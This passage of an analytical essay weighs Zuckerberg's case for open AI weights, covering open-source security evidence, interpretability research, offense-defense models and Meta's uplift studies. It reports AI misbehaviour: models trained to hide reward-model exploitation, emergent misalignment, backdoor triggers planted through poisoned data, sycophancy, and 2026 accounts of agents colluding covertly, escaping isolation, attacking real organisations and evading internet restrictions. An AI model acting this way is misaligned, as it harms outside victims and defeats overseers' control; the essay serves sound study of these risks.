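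Flaws in open-source code often survive for years. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) found that a vulnerability typically went undetected for 218 weeks, though GitHub cautioned that its method probably overstates the delay. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found average lifespans between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the collection of software. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) cites a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the flaws present from the start in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make a point of auditing their code. Once a flaw was detected, GitHub found that the community typically released a repair within 4.4 weeks, and that projects which applied it typically took one more week to do so.

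None of this shows that closed software does better, and Zuckerberg only needs open software to be safer than closed. Schryen and Rich (2010) compared 17 widely used packages, eight open and nine closed, including operating systems, browsers and office programs. The severity of the flaws depended on the type of application, and how well developers patched them depended on each developer's policy. Whether the source was open made no clear difference to either. Zuckerberg's claim that outside scrutiny has made open-source software more secure is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

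Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved that opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally under the standard model of how testing improves software. In that model, after defenders have spent *t* hours finding and repairing flaws, the chance that another hour of searching reveals a new one is about *K/t*, where *K* is a constant. If secrecy makes searching λ times harder, the defenders' *t* hours achieve only what *t*/λ hours would have achieved on an open system. More flaws therefore remain, and an hour of open searching would find one with a chance of λ*K/t*. But the attacker's search is also λ times harder, which reduces the chance to *K/t*, the same as for an open system.

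Some readers took this to mean that open systems are never better in practice. Anderson (2005) answered them in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Real systems depart from the model, and the departures determine whether openness helps. The model's assumption that defenders repair each flaw they find matters a great deal for AI.

### What researchers have learned from open weights

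Someone who uses a closed model can send it text and read the reply. Someone with the weights can also record and change the calculations inside the model as it answers, calculate how each word of the input affects the output, and train the model further to bring out behavior that its safety training suppressed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors without these methods can miss serious failures and struggle to explain the ones they find.

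*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to please the automated scoring systems used in training, including by exploiting their known errors, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the hidden aim. The three teams that had the weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange text with the model, failed. With four teams, this is only suggestive evidence for Zuckerberg's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. The successful teams also had more than Llama's users get, because Meta publishes the weights but not the training data.

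Open weights have also helped researchers understand a kind of unintentional harm. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When asked a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, the model then praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice in about 20% of its answers. The researchers discovered this effect through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, but they could not look inside GPT-4o to find out why it happened.

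Others turned to open models for that. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in much smaller open-weight models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. In a companion paper, the group calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when it gave harmful answers and when it gave harmless ones. Removing that difference made harmful answers much rarer, even in models fine-tuned on a different kind of bad advice. This work matters to the hospital that fine-tunes Llama on its own records, since some old records will contain mistakes.

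One such study, *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It found patterns of activity inside the models that accompany flattery, malice and making up facts. The researchers could use these patterns to detect when a model was drifting towards one of the traits and to predict which training data would push it there. Several of them worked with or for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but they chose open models that anyone could use to check the result.

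Closed developers can do this research too. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a similar internal pattern after examining emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. But outsiders have to trust what closed developers report, and they need permission for much of their own work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that the terms of service of leading AI companies discourage independent safety testing, because researchers who probe for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts.

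Meta made outside checking easier by publishing its security tests and a paper on the results, as Joshua Saxe, who works on security at the company, pointed out to a critic of the Llama 3.1 release. Mowshowitz thought we could learn little from such tests unless the testers had worked with a version stripped of its safeguards, since a determined user will have that version. Anyone who doubts Meta's results can make such a version of Llama 3.1 and test it, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4o.

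This supports the claim that outsiders can examine open models more closely, which is the strongest part of Zuckerberg's argument. It is weaker support for publishing every frontier model. Much of the research above used models far smaller than the leading ones, and Anthropic gave its three successful teams the weights without releasing them to the public. Casper and colleagues describe legal, physical and technical safeguards that would let a company give auditors deep access while keeping the weights private. But the company would then choose the auditors, whereas a graduate student with no connection to Meta can study Llama.

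### From finding a flaw to repairing it

Once someone had found Heartbleed, the error was easy to see. OpenSSL had failed to check a length, and the repair took a few lines. When a model recommends a dangerous dose, there is no faulty line to repair. The advice results from billions of numbers acting together, most of which also help the model do things correctly. Research like *Persona Vectors* finds broad tendencies, which is real progress, but nobody can yet read Llama's weights the way a programmer reads OpenSSL's code.

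A reader's comment under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a Linux news site's notice of the letter, compares the weights to machine code, which computers run and people can hardly read, and the training data to source code. On this view, Meta has published the equivalent of a finished program. Experts can learn a lot by taking such a program apart, but this differs from what Raymond described. The attacker who hid the xz backdoor relied on people reading source code but skipping compressed data, and a language model's weights consist entirely of the kind of data people skip.

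Unreleased training data can also hide planted text. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size tested, about 250 documents were enough to install a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and it is uncertain whether so few documents could install something worse in a frontier model. Outsiders cannot search Llama's data for planted text, but customers of closed models cannot search their suppliers' data either, so open weights offer little advantage here.

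A researcher who finds a serious fault in Linux can send a correction to the maintainers, who add it to the main version, and companies such as Red Hat pass it on to their users. McKay pointed out that AI has no equivalent. Thousands of altered copies of Llama exist, and nobody has an orderly way to bring their improvements back into the original. Farrugia-Roberts allowed that developers can share corrections as fine-tuning data or better instructions, which he counted as a limited advantage of open models. But a fault that comes from Llama 3.1's original training usually cannot be corrected until Meta's next model, and developers who want the improvement must then switch models and test their products again.

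He also doubted that outside scrutiny would reveal subtler harms, such as AI's influence on billions of people. A model that slightly encourages users' worst ideas may look normal in any single conversation, and its effects would appear only across many people over a long time. By then each application would have its own instructions and extra training, so it would be hard to work out whether these or the original model were responsible.

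A closed developer can change its model for all users at once. McKay's example was Google, which in February 2024 suspended Gemini's ability to draw people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. A closer match for Zuckerberg's worry came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI's testing had not prevented this. Users complained publicly, and within three days OpenAI began restoring the previous version. The public found the flaw without access to the weights, and hundreds of millions of users got the fix without having to do anything.

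If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and many people would have switched to it, but every copy of the faulty version would still have been available to anyone who preferred it. Ladish and Mowshowitz stressed this irreversibility when Llama 3.1 came out. Linux has a mild form of the same problem, because nobody can recall an old version of OpenSSL, and some servers remained exposed to Heartbleed for years. But a company with an exposed server is itself at risk, so it has a strong reason to update.

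### Users who do not want the repair

In his main objection, Mowshowitz argued that many eyes make Linux safer because "what is safe for the user is safe for others". When something goes wrong, the person running the software suffers most of the damage, and there is time to correct the mistake and try again. He expects neither to be true of much more capable AI. In that case, scrutiny helps only if everyone who runs a model wants it to be safe in the same sense. He granted that openness is an advantage overall against unintentional harm, but objected that Zuckerberg treats it as the only consideration.

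The hospital fits Zuckerberg's argument. If researchers show that its model confuses two drugs, the hospital will want the correction as much as its patients do. A company that sells an AI companion may not want a correction if researchers show that its model makes lonely users dependent on it, since the dependence keeps them paying. Although nobody there set out to hurt anyone, the company would have no commercial reason to install the correction.

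Mowshowitz somewhat overstates how well interests align in ordinary software. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, most of them running Linux, and used them to knock major websites offline. The owners hardly noticed, and many never changed the default passwords that had let the attackers in. Linux users can harm others through carelessness too. But the websites recovered within a day, and the device owners gained nothing from leaving their devices insecure, whereas the companion company would profit from its flaw.

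Mowshowitz also attacked Zuckerberg's division of harm into intentional and unintentional, because some damage comes from everyone following their own incentives. For example, one bank might save time by letting AI agents approve loans without human reviewers, and its competitors might feel they must do the same or lose customers. Each bank knows the risk and would prefer that all of them kept the reviewers. If this causes a financial crisis, Zuckerberg's definition makes the harm unintentional, because no bad actor intended it. But the crisis doesn't come from a hidden flaw, since the banks could understand their models perfectly and still be unable to stop. Mowshowitz noted that one could call the harm intentional because the banks chose the risk. In that case, nearly every company and government, including Meta, would count as a bad actor some of the time.

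Regulators could respond by requiring the banks to use human reviewers, whatever kind of model the banks use. Mowshowitz thinks open weights make this harder, because a rule that would otherwise apply to a few AI suppliers must apply to everyone who holds a copy of the model. That matters less for banks, which regulators already inspect, than for small firms and individuals.

The letter mentions both self-replicating models and "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity", so Mowshowitz was wrong to write that it leaves out existential and catastrophic risk altogether, without even a denial. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, read the passage in the same week as a claim that openness will prevent loss-of-control scenarios. Mowshowitz could fairly have said that the letter dismisses these risks in a sentence or two, with no reason beyond transparency and scrutiny.

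In the more detailed reply, Farrugia-Roberts argued that Raymond's law assumes people can report and fix a bug after it appears. That would be too late in many of the scenarios that worry researchers, in which a model gains an unexpected ability during training or further development and escapes control before anyone understands it. He added that wider access increases the number of developers who might recklessly push a model too far, adapting the slogan to "given enough fingers, all catastrophes are shallow". A defender of the letter could answer that wide access also gives researchers more time with today's weaker models, so that they learn about dangerous tendencies before stronger models have them. The studies of emergent misalignment are a small example. Which effect is larger depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear, which is still disputed.

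### The agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the harm that Zuckerberg had called futuristic came closer, from companies that keep their best models closed. On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It had been testing their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

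On 30 July Anthropic made a similar disclosure. According to the Anadolu news agency, three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, which ran on 15 systems.

By the letter's definition these were unintentional harms, since the people running the agents did not want them to attack anyone outside the test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the harms, and OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had gone public. This supports Zuckerberg's case because it shows that closed developers can badly misjudge their own models. Outsiders able to study the same models might have noticed the tendency sooner. It also undermines any suggestion that a model is under control because only its developer has it.

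OpenAI's next steps support the case for closed models. It contained the agents, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models could use tools. It could do this because those models ran on computers it controlled.

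An open developer has the same power until it publishes the weights. If Meta's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release test, Meta could have switched them off too and decided against releasing the model. After a release, thousands of people would set up their own tests and automated tasks with the model, some less carefully than OpenAI or Anthropic did. If a dangerous tendency then appeared, outside researchers might well understand it sooner than they would in a closed model, but each person running a copy would still have to be persuaded to stop.

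## The argument that well-resourced defenders will check bad actors

Some people will want to use Llama to do harm, and research into the model's faults will not stop them. To counter this kind of harm, which Zuckerberg calls intentional, he relies on defenders with more computing power. He accepts that individuals may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms from information already on the internet, and he argues that safety will then depend on the balance of power. If everyone has similar models, he argues, a government or large company can run many more copies than a lone criminal, and so can detect or block the criminal's plan. He therefore prefers a world in which AI is widely used and large actors can "check the power of smaller bad actors".

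Experiments can measure how much today's models help an attacker, but the harms Zuckerberg has in mind have not happened yet, so for now the argument depends on theory. It holds only if the side with more computing power wins and someone trustworthy with plenty of it is defending whatever the attacker targets. Critics of the letter doubted both assumptions.

### What Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel

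Zuckerberg had explained his thinking more fully in an interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in April 2024, when Meta released the first Llama 3 models. He asked Dwarkesh Patel to imagine a hacker sent back a year or two in time who knew every security hole found since. The hacker could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself and have the same power. Zuckerberg said open source is a large part of how society has dealt with such holes in ordinary software, because improvements reach banks, hospitals and governments instead of staying in one company's products. He expected widely used AI to harden systems gradually in the same way, until those systems kept one another in check.

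Mark Zuckerberg feared that one institution, such as an untrustworthy company or a hostile government, would have an AI "way more powerful than everyone else's". This worried him more than the risk of an AI doing something bad. He thought the best protection was a good open-source AI that became the standard.

Patel asked how, mechanically, open models would prevent someone from causing mayhem with a bioweapon. Zuckerberg returned to the example of hacking, saying that a weaker AI that attacks a system protected by a stronger one "will succeed less". Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons were different. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg replied, and agreed that it made sense to worry about them. He said Meta could try to keep some knowledge out of a model's training, but a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody else had an AI that could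 balance him.

Patel had already described how a future model might look at someone's Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. Even if its developer had trained the model to refuse, anyone with the weights could train the refusal away. Zuckerberg said this was true and "an issue", though he expected most people to use the model without modifying it. Three months later, the letter made the balance-of-power argument with no exception for biology.

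The letter also dropped the interview's claim that the defender wins by having the stronger AI. Instead, both sides have similar models, and the defender wins by having more computers to run them on.

### How Meta defends its own networks

Zuckerberg's example is Meta's defence of Facebook and Instagram. He told Patel that Meta sorts the harmful things people do there into 18 or 19 categories and builds AI systems to detect them. People do not get better at being racist, he said, so Meta's detectors improve faster than the people posting hate speech. But governments that interfere in elections come back with a new technique each time Meta blocks the last one. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was "at least winning" it, because its AI systems were improving faster than its opponents'.

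Mowshowitz replied that Meta has had some success protecting its networks because it has better tools than its attackers. If Meta gives attackers the same tools, it gives up the advantage that Zuckerberg credits for that success. Mowshowitz did not see why extra computing power alone should be decisive, and he noted that Zuckerberg does not explain this in the letter. He expected people to use Llama 3.1 for spam and phishing, much of it aimed at Meta's own users, but he thought the added harm would be small because spammers would hardly bother to pay for the largest model.

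Meta would still have advantages over a spammer with an identical model. It can see how billions of accounts behave, compare a suspicious message with millions of others, and delete the sender's account. This weakens Mowshowitz's objection as it applies to social networks. But Meta has these advantages because it owns the network, and nobody is in a similar position to watch everyone who might be growing a virus. Mowshowitz similarly argued that many forms of misuse have no clear defender in the way that Facebook has Meta.

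Farrugia-Roberts could not make sense of the argument. If a small-time criminal has a dangerous AI system, he wrote, it is most likely because a large company built one and released the weights. He compared Zuckerberg's answer to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He granted that criminals can also misuse closed models, whose safeguards often fail, but argued that OpenAI, unlike Meta, can at least watch for misuse.

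Zuckerberg's side has a partial answer, because dangerous abilities tend to spread even if nobody releases a model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, noted that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Better chips and methods bring any fixed level of ability within reach of more people, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train a better model for the same money, which the paper terms the performance effect. These developers therefore usually reach each new ability first, including dangerous ones, and can use it to build defences before others catch up. Even when models stop improving, the biggest spenders can run more copies, which is close to what Zuckerberg claims.

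In this model, however, the leaders have time to prepare because others must wait until they can afford to train something similar. Pilz and colleagues warn that publishing the weights lets everyone else skip that wait, and that nobody can reverse the decision. The developer can still prepare defences before the release, but only against dangers it has noticed. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a better model always helps the defender. They give the example of a program that predicts protein structures, which might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker program.

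### One success among many attempts

Miotti objected, Time reported, that an attacker "needs only to get lucky once", while the defender has to be lucky every time.

Suppose that *n* people each try to cause a disaster, that each has the same small chance *p* of succeeding, and that one attempt has no effect on the others. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

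1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If attackers make 1,000 independent attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If better defences halve each attempt's chance, the risk falls to about 39%. But if the release that improved the defences also doubles the number of attempts, the risk returns to about 63%.

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*. Wide release therefore helps only if it lowers *p* by a larger factor than it raises *n*. If ten times as many people try, the defences have to make each attempt more than ten times less likely to succeed. To bring the original 63% to 1% with no increase in attempts, each attempt's chance of success would have to fall to one in 100,000.

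Zuckerberg could accept all of this and still argue for release. Few people want to cause a disaster, and those who do may already misuse closed models, so a release might raise *n* very little. It might also greatly reduce *p* if it gave thousands of security teams a better tool. Miotti could reply that one of the few people who want a disaster might be enough to cause one. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, but it does show that having more resources than each attacker is not enough if the number of attackers grows.

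Attempts also affect one another in practice. If a software company repairs a flaw, every attacker who planned to use it fails at once. An attacker who finds a method that works can also publish it, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

Meta's experience is a poor guide to catastrophes partly because Meta can tolerate occasional failures. In the first example above, attackers succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average. That would be an excellent result for a company fighting spam, but if the attempts were releases of a deadly virus, the one success would cause a pandemic.

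### When both sides have more resources

Scholars of war often describe the balance between offence and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, objected that the ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if their spending grows at the same rate. For example, the second half of a border wall may add much more protection than the first, because invaders can go round a wall that covers only half the border.

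They applied this to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them, and the defender's is enough to find and repair *D*. If the two sides search independently, the defender will have repaired a fraction *D*/*N* of whatever the attacker finds. The attacker is left, on average, with

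*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found them all. The table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws and a defender who always works four times as hard as the attacker, as Zuckerberg would hope.

| Flaws the attacker can find | Flaws the defender can find | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 25 | 100 | 0 |

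When both sides double their effort from a low level, the attacker gains. The defender repairs more flaws, but most of the system is still unexamined, and the attacker finds twice as many flaws there. Once the defender has repaired more than half the flaws, further effort on both sides helps the defender, until no flaws remain to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' effort. If releasing model weights also increases everyone's effort, it could make software less safe for a while and much safer later.

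The formula also helps compare a release with its alternatives. Suppose a strong model doubles the number of flaws that anyone who has it can find. In the second row of the table, the attacker has six usable flaws without the model. If the developer publishes it, both sides find twice as many flaws and the attacker is left with four usable ones. If the developer gives it only to defenders, the attacker still finds 10 flaws, but the defender repairs 80 and only two are left. If the developer keeps it from nearly everyone, including defenders, the attacker still has six. With these invented figures, openness is better than secrecy but worse than giving defenders the model first. This supports Zuckerberg against a developer who shares with nobody, but not against one who can identify the people who need the model for defence and get it to them.

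Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but in practice programmers add them all the time. Defenders get lasting safety only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. But if AI tools tend to find the same flaws for attackers and defenders, defenders do better than the table suggests. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

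They give four conditions that together produce the pattern in the table. A defender who fully covers a point stops the attack there; with enough spending, the defender can cover every point; if the defender spends less, the attacker can find a gap; and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. Missiles fired at a ship probably break the second condition, since defensive missiles sometimes miss and too many of them would interfere with one another. If each defensive missile has an 80% chance of hitting, and the ship fires one at each incoming missile, on average two out of 10 get through. With 100 on each side, 20 get through, so the ship is worse off even though it has matched the attacker missile for missile.

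### Cybersecurity and the organisations that fall behind

Zuckerberg's argument best fits software, because defenders can in principle find every important flaw and send a repair to millions of machines. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing code can help defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and publication encourages programmers to fix them. An army gets no such benefit from publishing a map of its landmines, since outsiders can teach it little about where to put them.

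But many organisations don't install the repairs. The hospital that runs Llama on its own server also has scanners, booking systems and old computers that its staff cannot easily switch off for an update. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts, although Microsoft had published the repair two months earlier. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the theory's hopeful result for defenders depends on companies investing in defence. In the table, a defender who does nothing leaves all 25 flaws in the last row for the attacker to use.

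Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, had the same worry about poorer countries. A free model helps a country that could not afford to train its own, but the country would still need engineers, computers and a government able to act on what the model finds. Large actors can check bad actors on a poor country's behalf only if they choose to, and the letter gives no reason to expect they will.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't yet show whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, warns that AI can shift the balance unpredictably, because tools that find software flaws also help criminals exploit them. It leaves open whether AI built for defence will bring a net gain in security. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether there is a single balance to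 measure, since "balance" can refer to how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how much effort each side needs. If AI made attacks more frequent but less damaging, for instance, people would disagree about who had gained. The paper recommends working to favour defence, whichever side is ahead.

Zuckerberg assumes that the better-equipped side will be the defender. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the attacker had more computing power. Hugging Face had plenty of open models to defend itself with, but OpenAI's agents still got in. OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone, though, and one odd break-in cannot show how such contests usually end.

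### Why biology is harder

Miotti told Time that a new virus can "spread and kill in days, while deploying a treatment can take years". Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually quickly, but the first authorised doses still came about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. AI might speed up vaccine design, which is already the quickest step. It does much less to speed up trials, manufacturing and vaccinating billions of people, so an institution with 1,000 times a terrorist's computing power would not complete those steps 1,000 times faster.

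Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions show why defending against them would be difficult. Someone who repairs a software flaw knows what to repair and can test the result the same day. A vaccine usually protects against one virus or a few close relatives, so covering every point would mean preparing for every virus someone might design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is only one study, but it is consistent with the doubt Zuckerberg expressed to Patel.

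Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed defences that would work against many diseases at once. In a November 2023 essay, he called for speeding up technology, especially the kinds that protect people and do not centralise power. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrated these defences with an imagined epidemic in 2042. In it, most buildings already filter their air. People carry testers that detect the virus a day after scientists identify it, and about 60% of them wear masks or stay at home when a tester tells them to. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out.

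Filtered air helps even against an airborne virus that nobody has seen before, so in the earlier formula it lowers the chance of success for all such attacks at once. Widespread filtration would make Zuckerberg's argument more convincing for biology. But putting filters in schools, offices and trains depends more on funding than on AI models, and it takes years, whereas Meta can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

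The reply to his first essay that Buterin found most compelling was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before the world could build all these defences, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work down. In response, he proposed legal liability rules, including one that would make the owners of equipment responsible if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That rule would give the hospital a stronger reason to update its old computers. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. So although Buterin distrusts central authority, he does not assume that wide access will protect people in time.

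### The danger of one actor far ahead

Zuckerberg's critics still have to answer his worry about concentrated power. If only a few companies are allowed to build strong models, everyone else depends on their competence and good intentions. Platformer reported that some open-source advocates feared restrictions would create "a tiny cartel of vastly powerful AI companies". Buterin warns more generally that danger often comes from central institutions. His examples are the government-funded research that may have started the Covid pandemic and the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus was airborne.

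Buterin also sees a risk in spreading the technology widely. If attack is easier than defence, he argues, the result is either repeated catastrophes or a powerful protector who takes charge and stays in power. People who oppose concentrated power therefore have their own reason to care which technologies help attackers. An open model that made bioweapons easy to build might frighten the public into accepting far more surveillance than any licensing rule for AI companies would involve.

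It is also uncertain how well open weights prevent power from becoming concentrated. Zuckerberg's safety argument requires computing power to matter enough that a government can stop a criminal who has the same model. But if it matters that much, a company or an authoritarian state with enormous data centres also has a great advantage over everyone else who has the model. Open weights could still provide both safety and some protection against concentrated power, since stopping one criminal takes less computing power than dominating millions of people. They would also spare those millions from having to ask a rival's permission to use AI. Still, the more Zuckerberg relies on computing power for safety, the less a free copy of Llama protects people from whoever has the most of it. Chaudhry's reminder that large actors may be malign is therefore a problem for his claims about both safety and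 concentration.

Zuckerberg writes as though the choice were between a world with open models and one without them. Mowshowitz called this a false choice and said the real dispute was over whether open models should be subject to a limit on their abilities at any given time, or to ordinary safety rules. If the limit rose each year, the public would get models somewhat behind the best, and defenders would have that time to find and fix the weaknesses the best models can exploit.

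Defenders with early access to closed models may not have long before open models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones. A software company could fix a lot in that time, but a hospital might only just have installed the previous update, and the first Covid vaccine took more than three times as long to be authorised.

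## Experiments and recorded misuse

Zuckerberg's argument about defenders mostly concerns future harms, but his letter also proposes a standard that researchers can apply now: judging a model by the harm it enables beyond what people can already do with a web search. If a chatbot tells a would-be poisoner only what a few searches would turn up, keeping it private doesn't make anyone safer.

### What to compare a model with

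Five months before the letter, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a fuller version of this standard. The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the harm from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already make possible. To measure it, they set out six steps, which one can follow using the example of criminals who email a hospital's staff while posing as its IT department:

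1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already write such emails themselves or with a closed model.
3. Establish the existing defences. Spam filters block many such emails, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, for example that more staff give away their passwords.
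5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with better filters.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as whether filters will improve as quickly as the emails.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. This meant that none of the six, on its own, showed that open models had made the world more dangerous, though the researchers stressed that it didn't make the studies wrong.

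They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers have had tools for this for years, and defenders can use the same tools with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Forgers have long used Photoshop, but a user can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. People with no skill can then use the adapted model. Llama 3.1 doesn't make images, so this harm can't be blamed on it. But the case shows that an open model can fail Zuckerberg's test, since a search engine can't produce fake images of a particular person.

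The US government reached its own view a week after the letter. President Biden's 2023 executive order had asked for a report on open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, produced. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. NTIA concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, including on how long open models take to match closed ones, and to prepare to act if the risks grew. In a fact sheet of 30 July 2024, NTIA summarised this as monitoring without mandated restrictions. This was a good result for Meta, though NTIA had not found that open weights were safe.

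NTIA also defined marginal risk more narrowly than Zuckerberg did. It counted only risks that exceeded those from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from existing open models. Under the last condition, a new open model that is no more dangerous than the previous one adds no marginal risk, even if both are far more dangerous than Google. Zuckerberg's test is stricter here because it compares models with search results, which don't become more capable with each model release. NTIA acknowledged the problem, writing that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to distribute another.

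### Meta's studies with volunteers

In an uplift study, researchers give people a harmful task, or a harmless one that needs similar skills, and compare how well they do with and without a model's help. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two, one on hacking and one on planning chemical and biological attacks.

For the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 internal volunteers, 31 with experience of attacking computer systems and 31 novices. They first attempted a simulated attack with access to the internet but no language model, then a different attack of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta counted how many phases of each attack they completed. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with Llama.

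Every volunteer used Llama on the second attempt, so the experiment could not separate the model's help from the effect of practice. Practice would tend to make Llama look more useful than it was, which makes the result more reassuring. But if the second challenge was harder, that could have hidden some real help. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have dealt with both problems.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's separate paper on Llama's hacking abilities, discusses the limits of this study more openly. Success rates varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects. The paper also reports "marginal benefits for novices", which were not statistically significant. A small benefit to novices may still matter, because Llama is free and there are many more novices than experts.

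In the second study, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, calculation tools and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan on its accuracy, its detail, how well it would avoid detection and its chance of success.

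The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, either overall or in separate analyses of the 70B and 405B models and of chemical and biological plans. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of helping such attacks. Giving the teams a search tool and a library of papers made this a tougher test than giving them only a chatbot. But a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and because Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores, outsiders can't tell how much help from Llama the study might have missed.

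The result matched earlier work. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, which found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Kapoor's group added that information may not be the main obstacle. A person with a good plan still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which a six-hour planning exercise cannot test.

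### What Llama could do alone

Wan and colleagues also tested the models without human partners. They had Llama carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on a computer with known weaknesses. The models were good at finding which services the computer was running, but they failed to break in during any of the 20 runs with the 70B model or the 23 with the 405B. On small programs written to contain flaws, the 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo, a leading closed model, by 23%. Wan and colleagues considered this incremental progress and warned that tiny programs don't resemble real software.

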